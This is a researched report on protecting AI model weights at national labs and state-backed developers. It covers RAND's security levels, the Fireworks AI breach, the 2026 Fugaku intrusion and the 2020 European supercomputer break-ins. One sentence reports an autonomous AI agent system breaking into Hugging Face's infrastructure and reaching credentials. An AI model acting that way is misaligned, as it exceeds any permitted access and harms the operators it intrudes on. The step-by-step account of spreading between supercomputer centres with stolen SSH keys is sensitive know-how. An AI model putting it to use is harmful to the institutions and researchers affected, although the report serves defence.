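# Security of AI model weights at national laboratories and state-backed developers

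## What model weights are, who holds them and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and securing them means preventing their theft or unauthorised copying. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. Most research on weight security concerns a handful of American companies that build frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and North America now also pay for their own models, which universities, research institutes and startups build on shared supercomputers or in rented data centres. These are state-backed developers, meaning public institutes, university groups, consortia or companies that build models with substantial government money, computing or direction. A site is any place that stores or runs a usable copy of the weights, whoever owns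 them. A developer may use several sites and share them with other developers.

### Weights, checkpoints and the size of the files

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a very large set of other numbers called weights, or parameters, and turns the result back into text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training because a crash on a machine with thousands of chips could otherwise destroy weeks of work. The finished model is the last checkpoint, usually after extra training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A late checkpoint from before that extra training can therefore have most of the finished model's ability but few of its safeguards.

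A thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to run it, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024): computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Rebuilding the same model from scratch would take the data, the methods and the training run, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen weights with stolen know-how. A new training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, while a weight file gives its holder a working model at once.

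A developer also has no control over a copy on someone else's machine. A company that serves its model over the internet can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and correct faults for every user at once, but none of these measures affect the copy. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but they are fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites research in which people disabled a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data resists this kind of retraining about ten times better than defences added afterwards, though the model can also lose some useful knowledge.

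The size of a weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters. In the common 16-bit format each takes two bytes:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes.

A byte is eight bits, so the file is 1,120 billion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second carries it in a little under 19 minutes. At 100 gigabits per second, a speed that large research networks offer, the transfer takes about 11 seconds if the disks at both ends can keep up. A thief willing to lose some accuracy can first round each parameter to four bits, which shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

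Checkpoints that allow training to resume are larger, because they also store the running averages that the training method uses. With Adam, a widely used method, a checkpoint typically takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or nearly a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) for the same 70-billion-parameter model. Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need the extra data.

In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes and considered this an advantage for defenders, since very large transfers are easier to notice and block. The advantage is probably smaller at a scientific computing centre, where climate modellers and physicists routinely move terabytes of data.

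### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

Whether a site is secure depends on which attackers it has to keep out. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by their staff, time, money and existing access, and defined a security level (SL) for each class, meaning the protection that would probably stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same classes in 2026.

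| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
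| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Access only through software that resists copying; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the speed at which data can leave; chips that protect the weights even during use |
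| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers of defence |

The levels are cumulative, and the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for an ordinary research institution. An SL2 system has no defence against insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it or are pressured or tricked. RAND called them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 reduces the number of people with direct access to the weights and gives the rest an interface that lets them use the model without reading the file. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number with direct access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A university consortium whose researchers share checkpoints between institutions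 would have to change how it works to meet such a limit.

At SL4, the size of the weights file helps protect it from theft. If the hardware lets only one megabit per second out of the machine that holds the weights, copying out a 140-gigabyte model takes 13 days and a one-terabyte model about three months. The experts disagreed about this measure too. Some called it extremely useful, while others expected it to fail and to interfere with legitimate work.

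Agreement was good on the lower levels but poor on the upper two. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would already stop every attacker to the view that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

A model's weights are only as secure as the weakest site with a usable copy. An extra, less protected copy is one of the 38 routes on the list, and it defeats good security everywhere else. The number of sites holding weights is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of developers.

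### Where the leading companies stand

AI companies do not publish their security level. The most specific public estimate comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk given in May 2025. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. She estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, a few very advanced ones might have begun on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. She also said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. According to the table above, a company that allows this has not finished SL2.

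Thiergart's figures are one well-placed person's impression, and by December 2026 they are a year and a half old. Later publications are vaguer but consistent with them. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that some developers had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and that others had made no public security commitment. A commitment is weaker evidence than a test. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the field's most important task. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations.

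On this evidence, the best-funded developers in the world were still working towards a defence against criminals and disgruntled staff, and defending against the strongest states was a separate and harder problem. These estimates cover the leading companies. There are no equivalent estimates for universities and public institutes, so it is unsafe to assume either that they match the companies or that they all fall far below them.

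### The state-backed developers

The table gives one prominent effort for each of eight places. Several of these countries fund others as well.

| Country | Developer and model | Where the model was trained | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre: Apertus | Alps supercomputer, Lugano | Yes, September 2025 |
| Spain | Barcelona Supercomputing Center: ALIA | MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | Yes, 2025 |
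| European Union | EuroLLM, a consortium of universities and companies | MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | Yes, 9-billion-parameter model in December 2024 |
| Japan | National Institute of Informatics: LLM-jp | Rented commercial cloud, for the 172-billion-parameter model | Yes, December 2024 |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and others in a government programme | Commercial data centres, partly on government-funded chips | Yes, first models around the turn of 2026 |
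| India | Sarvam AI, with support from the IndiaAI Mission | Data centres in India, on subsidised chips | Yes, 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute: Falcon | Amazon's cloud, for the 180-billion-parameter model of 2023 | Yes, since 2023 |
| United States | Allen Institute for AI: Olmo, with National Science Foundation money | Data centre in Texas and Google's cloud in Iowa, for Olmo 2 | Yes, since 2024 |

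Every developer in the table has published weights that anyone may download, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them. RAND left such open-weight models out of its analysis for this reason. A thief could still take what these developers have not released: checkpoints from a model in training, a version awaiting publication, private training data, or another organisation's closed model running on the same machines. The last is a real possibility in the United States, where Los Alamos National Laboratory arranged in 2025 to run an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer.

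Training sites do not correspond exactly to countries either. The Spanish and European models were both trained on the same machine in Barcelona, so an intruder with full control of it at the right moment could have reached both projects' checkpoints. Other developers rented computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, whose security may well be better than a university's. The cloud provider then protects the building and the hardware, while the developer is still responsible for its own passwords and any copies its staff download.

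More national efforts probably mean more places to steal weights from, since most new projects store weights somewhere new. Judging whether they also increase the risk of theft requires three further facts about each site.

A shared supercomputer gives intruders more possible ways in than a company's training cluster, which can be restricted to a small staff. The supercomputer has to admit hundreds or thousands of outside researchers over the internet, and an intruder could get in through any of their accounts.

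The same storage system may hold nothing of interest one month and a nearly finished, unreleased model the next. News of a break-in at an AI institute therefore does not establish that the intruder could have accessed any weights.

Strong models are already free to download. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed since January 2025. A national model weaker than the best free ones would therefore give a thief little extra capability, however poorly its owner guards it.

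A developer can also take capability from a stronger model without a break-in, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three American agencies accused six firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation transfers only part of what the stronger model can do, and it requires access to that model's answers. Weights therefore remain especially valuable to a thief when the developer has withheld the model altogether, or when the thief wants an exact copy to study for weaknesses.

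An intruder might also sabotage a model instead of copying it. Thiergart argued that security would matter even if China drew level with the United States, because rivals would then have more reason to sabotage each other's models. This argument applies most strongly to countries in a close race at the frontier. It applies less strongly to a public model that a government uses in its own services, though a secret change to the weights could still do harm even when anyone can download them for free.

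### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. They counted leaks separately from theft. People with authorised access had put the weights of Meta's LLaMA online in 2023 and those of a Mistral model in 2024.

The absence of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. But criminals usually sell or publish what they take, and a stolen frontier model on open sale would be hard to hide, so the absence of known thefts is better evidence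 about criminals than about states.

Two incidents in 2026 bear on whether the finding still holds. The first was at Hugging Face, the main public host of open-weight models. In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models. The intrusion was serious, but the disclosure reports no theft of weights, and most of the weights on the site are free to download anyway.

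The second incident, at Fireworks AI, did involve model weights. The Californian company runs and tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October intruders used stolen internal credentials to reach keys that belonged to a small number of those customers. On 23 and 24 October they broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, moved from there to Fireworks' development systems, and ran their own program, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported the company's warning to customers on 9 November.

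Reports differ on what the intruders reached at Fireworks AI. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished model weights of a few customers, along with billing records and fragments of datasets. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also mentions model weights, while *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) refers more generally to datasets and other AI-related data. The intruders may have accessed weights without copying them, and these reports do not establish that they took complete, usable weights.

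The December 2025 finding needs a qualification a year later, because a company has now acknowledged unauthorised access to unreleased weights. As of early December 2026, however, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The Fireworks weights probably belonged to less capable models. The software company Notion, one of the affected customers, had used the service to run open-weight models, and many of the models that customers tune on such a platform start as free downloads. A half-finished tuned version adds little capability to the original, though it may contain traces of the customer's private data.

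Greig describes a financially motivated group and a wider wave of "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal a company's credentials for AI models and resell the access. Investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in one day. In RAND's terms, these attackers were SL3 at most, and they reached customers' unreleased weights through a supplier's supplier.

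## The November 2026 intrusion at Japan's Fugaku and Rikyu supercomputers

In November 2026, a few weeks after the break-ins at Fireworks AI, an intruder got into the network that RIKEN (理化学研究所), a government-funded research institute, uses to run Japan's national supercomputer, Fugaku. The intruder collected 430 private login keys that users had stored on Fugaku and tried some of them on computers elsewhere. The incident also exposed personal data on users of Rikyu, RIKEN's new supercomputer for AI. RIKEN has not reported the theft of any model weights, and it has found no concrete evidence that research results left the system. Fugaku was still offline in early December.

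### The two machines and the models trained on them

RIKEN developed Fugaku with Fujitsu. The machine topped the world speed rankings in June 2020, and RIKEN opened it to outside researchers in March 2021. It is used mainly for simulation in scientific research and in industrial and military technology, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026). Fugaku is the largest machine in HPCI, a national programme through which researchers can apply for time on shared supercomputers. HPCI covers Fugaku and systems at 14 research institutions (浅見, *「富岳」とHPCIの利用について*, 2025).

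Fugaku has no GPUs, the chips developers use for most AI training, but researchers have trained at least one language model on it, Fugaku-LLM. The Next Platform covered this 13-billion-parameter model from Fujitsu, RIKEN and several partners in May 2024. The team used nearly 14,000 of Fugaku's roughly 159,000 processors and then published the weights.

Rikyu is much better suited to AI than Fugaku. According to RIKEN (2026), it has 1,600 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and a top speed of about 15.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second in the 8-bit format. RIKEN built it partly to develop large models for scientific research and partly for outside projects that apply AI to science. According to 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), RIKEN planned to start full operation in July 2026 but did so only on 14 October, less than four weeks before the intrusion.

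It is not clear whether anyone had trained a large language model on Rikyu by then, but a rough calculation limits what the machine could have produced. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. If Rikyu sustains a tenth of its top speed on ordinary 16-bit training, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, the whole machine would need:

- for a model like Fugaku-LLM, trained on 380 billion tokens: 6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3 × 10²² calculations, or about five and a half hours
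- for a model like the larger Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about seven weeks

Four weeks was therefore enough to train many small models but not a model like Apertus, even if a single project used the whole machine. RIKEN could have started a larger run during the months of preparation, but an intruder in early November would more probably have found small models and early checkpoints on Rikyu than a large finished model.

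### How the intruder got in

The intruder got in through a public web page that displayed Fugaku's operating status, not through a user's account. They then reached the internal network that RIKEN uses to manage the machine and tampered with several servers. RIKEN later found scripts that the intruder had planted or altered on some of these servers, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026).

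RIKEN's explanation of how the intruder got in changed as it investigated. Its first report, on 16 November, listed repairing "the exploited software vulnerability" first among its planned countermeasures. On 3 December it told a committee of the education and science ministry that the intruder had exploited a combination of individual settings, not a software flaw. The difference matters to other centres because a flaw in a common program usually gets a patch, and any site can check whether it has installed it. A combination of settings, however, may be unique to one site, and each setting can look harmless until somebody examines how they work together.

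| Date and time in Japan | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Earliest unauthorised access that RIKEN has found |
| 12 November | RIKEN and its maintenance contractor detect suspicious traffic and start to investigate |
| 13 November, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the intrusion |
| 13 November, 22:07 | RIKEN isolates the system that the intruder came in through |
| 14 November, 04:30 | RIKEN shuts down Fugaku and blocks outside access |
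| 14 November, 20:20 | RIKEN replaces its administrators' keys |
| 15 November, 10:51 | RIKEN informs the other HPCI institutions |
| 15 November, 16:18 | RIKEN emails users, stops all remaining jobs and cancels every user's login key for Fugaku |
| 16 November | First public report |
| 20 November | Second public report, with the number of stolen keys |
| 3 December | Report to the ministry committee on the cause |

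The times come from 日本時事新聞 and GameBusiness.jp. The intruder had about two days inside before anyone noticed, and possibly almost four before RIKEN closed the way in. RIKEN shut down Fugaku 12 hours after confirming the intrusion, a defensible delay for a national machine running many users' jobs. Its 42-hour delay in telling the other HPCI institutions is harder to defend, because some of the stolen keys could have opened accounts there, although RIKEN may not have known about the keys at first. News of the break-in reached the public before RIKEN announced it. According to *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问* (钱, 2026), posts about the warning emails circulated on X from 15 November.

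On 5 November, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office had warned businesses about this kind of attack. The office believed attackers were searching public websites on a large scale, probably using AI, and it had confirmed break-ins through administration pages and functions that their owners had never meant to expose. It advised organisations to check what outsiders could reach and to keep that to a minimum. Entry through Fugaku's status page fits the warning well, but RIKEN has not linked its intruder to any wider campaign.

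### The exposed data and the 430 keys

The intruder reached records on 4,222 Fugaku users and up to 375 Rikyu users. The Rikyu records, which RIKEN kept in the same login system as the Fugaku accounts, contained names and email addresses. The Fugaku records also included postal addresses, employers, telephone numbers and the type of identity document each person had shown. RIKEN has found no sign that copies of the identity documents leaked. In its first report, RIKEN said the records may have leaked. After searching its logs further, partly with AI, it found traces of access to the additional details and said in its second report that it would respond as though the data had leaked, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026).

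Such a list is useful to anyone who wants to deceive, bribe or put pressure on people with access to advanced computing. RIKEN also holds information about its users that is more sensitive than what it has reported exposed. Under its data policy, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」利用者及び HPCI-ID 保有者の個人に関するデータの取扱について* (2020), it records their nationality and whether they, their family or their colleagues belong to a military organisation. It has a reason to ask because of Japanese export controls. RIKEN's second report referred to "other attribute information" among the exposed records, which leaves open whether the intruder saw any of those answers.

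The keys are the greater danger to other institutions. SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer, uses pairs of keys. The user places the public key on each computer they want to use and keeps the private key secret. When the user connects, their software uses the private key to produce a signature, which the remote computer checks against the public key. The private key is an ordinary file, and anyone who copies it can produce the same signatures.

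A private key should normally stay on its owner's computer. But researchers often need to move data between supercomputers, and the easiest way is to store a private key on the first machine so that it can log in to the second. Some Fugaku users had done this, and the intruder gathered the key files from their home directories, which are users' personal storage areas. The login software usually also keeps a list of the computers a user has connected to in the same folder as the key, and a thief can use that list to find where to try it.

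Of the 430 keys, 233 had no passphrase, so the thief could use them immediately. The other 197 were encrypted with passphrases, but the thief could try guesses on their own machine with no limit on attempts. Guessing would probably find a short or common passphrase but would not find a long random one.

RIKEN cancelled every user's login key on 15 November, which closed Fugaku to anyone holding those keys, but the 430 stolen keys opened computers elsewhere. Each stolen key kept working until someone removed the matching public key from the computer that accepted it, so RIKEN had to contact the affected users one by one and ask them to do this. Until they did, the intrusion could spread to other centres, as happened among European academic supercomputing centres in 2020.

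The intruder tried to use some of the credentials, but accounts differ on how far the attempts got. 神戸新聞's *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026) reported traces of actual connections to outside systems, while GameBusiness.jp, describing the December report, mentioned only attempts. Contacting an outside system leaves a trace whether or not the login succeeds, which may explain the difference. By late November RIKEN had not named the outside systems or said whether the intruder had damaged them.

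On the day the incident became public, Kyoto University's computing department decided to require multifactor authentication on its own supercomputer, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which relayed reporting by Nikkei Asia. Under this requirement, someone with a stolen key also needs something else to log in, such as a code from the user's phone. This protects an institution even if it doesn't know which of its users have lost keys. But it also creates a problem for programs that move data between centres overnight, because nobody is present to enter a code.

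In its security white paper, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021), RIKEN accepted responsibility for protecting the machine, its storage and its network, and made users responsible for their own data and credentials. By that division, RIKEN was at fault for the break-in, and users were at fault for the 233 keys without a passphrase. But RIKEN was able to count those keys after the theft, so it could presumably have searched for them beforehand and warned their owners.

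HPCI had an earlier breach in 2021, when an intruder gained administrator access to a University of Tokyo server that managed accounts for the programme. According to 東京大学情報基盤センター's *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021), the access lasted from 15 September to 5 October and may have exposed about 400 user IDs with their encrypted passwords. The university had found no further damage at the time. No public evidence connects the two incidents, but both put credentials at risk in a system that many institutions share.

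### Whether the intruder could have copied model weights

The intruder probably had enough access to copy other users' files. Yoshihiro Seki, the education and science minister, said at a press conference on 17 November that someone had taken keys giving administrator access to servers that make up Fugaku, 日本時事新聞 reported. On most systems, an administrator can read any user's files, including model checkpoints, unless the user has encrypted them. Copying the 26-gigabyte weights of a model like Fugaku-LLM over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take only about three and a half minutes.

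There is much less evidence about what the intruder did with this access. Since its first report, RIKEN has said that the intruder may have taken research files, among other data, but that it has no concrete evidence that research results leaked. *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 21 November that RIKEN still did not know what had left its network. RIKEN repeated its position in December, after three weeks of investigation. That is mildly reassuring, but someone with administrator access can often delete or alter the logs that would have recorded any copying.

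It is less clear whether the intruder entered Rikyu. RIKEN named both machines in the titles of its notices, but the only loss it specified for Rikyu was the names and email addresses in the shared login system. Jiji Press's *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026) reported that research data from users of both machines might also have leaked. RIKEN did not mention in its first report whether it had shut down Rikyu as well. If the intruder never entered Rikyu, the machine more likely to hold unpublished models was not exposed.

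RIKEN has not identified the attacker or a motive. Both criminals who sell access to computers and intelligence services that target a particular laboratory collect login keys. An attacker in RAND's third class, which consists of crime syndicates and insiders, could have used the method described so far, as could a state. RIKEN has reported the intrusion to police in Saitama and Hyogo prefectures and is setting up an inquiry committee with outside experts.

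### Security spending and the separation of networks

Nikkei Asia put Fugaku's running costs for the 2026 financial year at about 14 billion yen ($88 million), including about 13 billion yen for electricity, utilities and other operating expenses. RIKEN said the total includes security but acknowledged that security was a small part of it. 凤凰网 repeated these figures but gave no separate amount for security.

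The small share is weak evidence of neglect, because Fugaku uses so much electricity that even a generous security budget would be small beside its power bill. RIKEN was also spending on improvements before the intrusion. Its *Notice on the use of single tendering procedures* (2026), publicly available in April, concerned an update to Fugaku's security-related systems. More money might have paid for more people to review the settings, but the budget figures do not show that a shortage of money caused the break-in.

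Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, told Nikkei Asia that because the intruder had compromised several servers, investigators needed to check whether RIKEN had properly separated its important internal systems from those open to the internet and adequately restricted access between them. RIKEN's plans support his concern, since it intends to separate its public services from its management network, rebuild the affected servers and redesign the network before deciding when to restart Fugaku. It has also switched off the public status page, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026).

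Nikkei Asia also described a conflict between security and openness. RIKEN had been making Fugaku easier for outside researchers to use, partly because Japanese research institutes increasingly depend on money from companies, but easier access also gives attackers more opportunities. Yoshioka agreed that institutions have to balance the two. In this case, though, better separation would have inconvenienced researchers very little. A status page only needs the management network to send figures to a public server, and that server never needs to open a connection back. The conflict is more serious for logins and data transfers, which researchers cannot do without.

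Security practice may also have fallen behind the attackers. A senior official at the education and science ministry told Nikkei Asia that Japan had been strengthening its defences for two or three years. But the official believed the threat had grown so much faster in recent months that extending the existing measures was no longer enough.

### The unauthorised access at Sakura Internet

Commercial providers have had intrusions too. Sakura Internet is a listed Japanese cloud company whose purchases of AI chips the government has subsidised since 2023. In 2026 it disclosed unauthorised access to its systems and published three notices about it. The last, on 10 September, gave the results of its investigation and a plan for repairs. According to Timewell (2026), even in the third notice the company did not identify the attacker, how they got in or any flaw they had exploited. The company said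 it was withholding technical details for security reasons, and it had published nothing newer by 6 November.

RIKEN disclosed more than Sakura did, naming the entry point in its first report, giving the number of stolen keys four days later and correcting its explanation of the cause within three weeks. Sakura's caution is understandable if other systems still have the same weakness, but it makes the incident harder to learn from. No one has established that Sakura was hosting the training of a national model at the time, so the incident is not evidence that an intruder came close to such a model's weights. But Sakura's account leaves out the route and the attacker, so a state-backed developer that rents machines from Sakura would have to ask the company directly to rule this out.

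## The 2020 break-ins at European academic supercomputing centres

In May 2020, more than a dozen academic supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland went offline within a few days. Intruders had been using researchers' stolen login keys to move from one centre to the next, and at some centres they had taken full control of machines. The keys stolen from Fugaku six years later could be used in the same way. No one has publicly identified the 2020 intruders, and their motive is still in dispute. At least two of the affected centres have since trained national language models.

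### How a shared supercomputer works

A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Researchers log in over the internet to one of a few login nodes, where they prepare their programs and data. They submit a job to the scheduler, which queues the work and starts it when enough compute nodes are free. The login nodes and compute nodes share a file system, so a job can find its data wherever it runs. Training a language model is one such job. It may run for weeks, saving checkpoints to the shared file system, and the team training the model can open them from a login node.

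All users share the login nodes, so the University of Tokyo forbids running large parallel jobs there. An intruder who controls a login node can therefore watch everyone who logs in through it.

Many supercomputer users have accounts on more than one machine. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes the British system as it stood in 2020. About 40 universities had their own machines, about six regional machines formed the next tier, and the national supercomputer, ARCHER in Edinburgh, was at the top. Researchers started on their own university's machine and moved up as their work grew. The heaviest users, and their students, had accounts on as many machines as they could get.

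A national centre could not exclude outside users without defeating its purpose. ARCHER cost £43 million, compared with £1.2 million for the University of Bath's machine, Balena, so most researchers can use a machine of ARCHER's size only if someone shares one. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich was among the victims. Its director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that open science benefits from worldwide cooperation between experts, but that in this case the cooperation had been disastrous.

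### The shutdowns of May 2020

| Date | Centre | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Edinburgh | Closes ARCHER |
| 11 May | Stuttgart, Karlsruhe, Ulm and Tübingen | Announce the shutdown of five machines |
| 13 May | Bath | Takes Balena offline |
| 13 May | Barcelona | Security researcher Felix von Leitner claims that a supercomputer there has shut down |
| 14 May | Jülich | Shuts down JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS |
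| 14 May | Dresden | Shuts down Taurus |
| 14 May | LRZ, near Munich | Discloses a breach and disconnects a machine |
| 14 May | CSCS, Switzerland | Shuts down its systems |
| 21–22 May | Edinburgh and Bath | Reopen ARCHER and Balena |
| 27 May | CSCS | Announces that users have access again |
| Mid-June | Karlsruhe | Reopens two machines but bans SSH keys |

Most of the early dates come from ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, and the others come from Davenport and the centres themselves. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2020) announced on 16 May that it had detected malicious activity and closed outside access. When it reopened, it confirmed that its systems had gone down two days before the announcement.

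The centres disclosed the attack in a different order from the one in which it reached them. Davenport, who led Bath's response, saw strong evidence that the intruders were in German systems before they entered British ones, probably through ARCHER. Jülich told the German branch of the manufacturer Cray, and Cray warned Edinburgh, yet Jülich shut down its own machines three days after Edinburgh did. Kranzlmüller dated the first known intrusions to the beginning of 2020, so the attackers may have had access for months before anyone raised a general alarm.

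The Barcelona case is the least well supported of these, since it rests on von Leitner's blog post. The British company Cado Security found that someone in Spain had uploaded samples of the malware to a public scanning service (*Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers*, 2020). This makes a Spanish victim more likely but doesn't identify the centre.

### From one stolen key to control of a machine

LRZ gave the clearest official explanation on 21 May, which Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks* quoted. Intruders had combined two weaknesses: private SSH keys with no passphrase, taken from users' accounts on outside systems, and a software flaw that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. Davenport and an anonymous British administrator whom Cado quoted add the remaining steps:

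1. The intruder copies an unprotected private key from a researcher's account at one centre.
2. The researcher's SSH files list the other computers they have used, and sometimes the user name and key for each.
3. The intruder logs in to one of those computers as the researcher and exploits a flaw in the operating system to become its administrator.
4. As administrator, the intruder can search every other user's files for more keys, and the process starts again at the next centre.

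The fourth step explains why the attack spread so widely. One careless researcher could expose a whole centre and, through it, every other centre its users visited. Administrators could do little to prevent this because, as Davenport pointed out, they hold only the public half of a user's key and cannot tell whether the private half has a passphrase, or even which computer it is on.

Not every victim lost keys in this way. The response team of EGI, which coordinates computing for European research, reported that some centres had found altered SSH programs. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) later described how such a program works. It had found malware called Kobalos on several research supercomputers, usually with a modified SSH client that recorded the user name and password of anyone who used it to connect to another machine. A passphrase does not protect a user who types it into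 a program that the intruder controls. Kobalos was in use before the 2020 wave, and neither ESET nor the centres could link it to those break-ins.

Once the intruders had administrator rights, they installed two small programs. One gave them an administrator's command line whenever they ran it, even from an ordinary user's account. The other erased their traces from the logs. They built both programs on each victim's machine, so the copies differed from centre to centre, and a search for an exact copy of one could miss the others.

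No one has publicly established which flaw gave them those rights. Cado suspected a Linux flaw discovered in 2019, in which case prompt updates would have stopped the attack. Davenport thought it was probably a flaw that nobody had yet reported, and in June 2026 he said that people without access to classified information still did not know. Even if Cado was right, many centres could not have updated quickly. Emptying a large machine of running jobs can take a week or more, so Bath updated Balena about once a year. Balena's version of Linux was out of date, and the company that had assembled the machine had gone out of business.

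Bath's records also show how little time a centre has to respond. Bath received a warning by email late on 11 May, under a subject line that Davenport called weak. At 16:16 on 12 May its security manager reported that one suspect account had access to Balena. At 18:04 Balena's administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained control of it, but by 14:40 the next day believed that someone had. The university's filters also classified its messages about the incident as spam. It was late on 13 May before the team running Isambard, a regional machine, suggested that other centres disable all SSH keys. According to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020), Isambard's operators took it offline and found no evidence that anyone had got in.

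### The disputed motive

EGI's response team wrote that a malicious group was targeting academic data centres for "CPU mining purposes". Mining earns cryptocurrency, in this case Monero, by doing calculations. Monero suits someone stealing computing time because ordinary processors can mine it, supercomputers have tens of thousands of them, and the owner pays for the electricity. There is good evidence of mining at some centres. Duo's *Supercomputer Sites Still Struggling After Attacks* quoted EGI's findings that the intruders used some machines to mine and others to relay traffic, and that in at least one case they mined only at night to avoid detection.

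Other centres showed no sign of mining. Edinburgh said that reports connecting its incident with mining were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). EGI described two incidents and found mining software in only one. The other involved small files that gave administrator access and erased logs. SecurityWeek quoted EGI as saying the incidents "may or may not be correlated", but Cado thought they were linked because the intruders had logged in from the same hijacked computer in Kraków in both.

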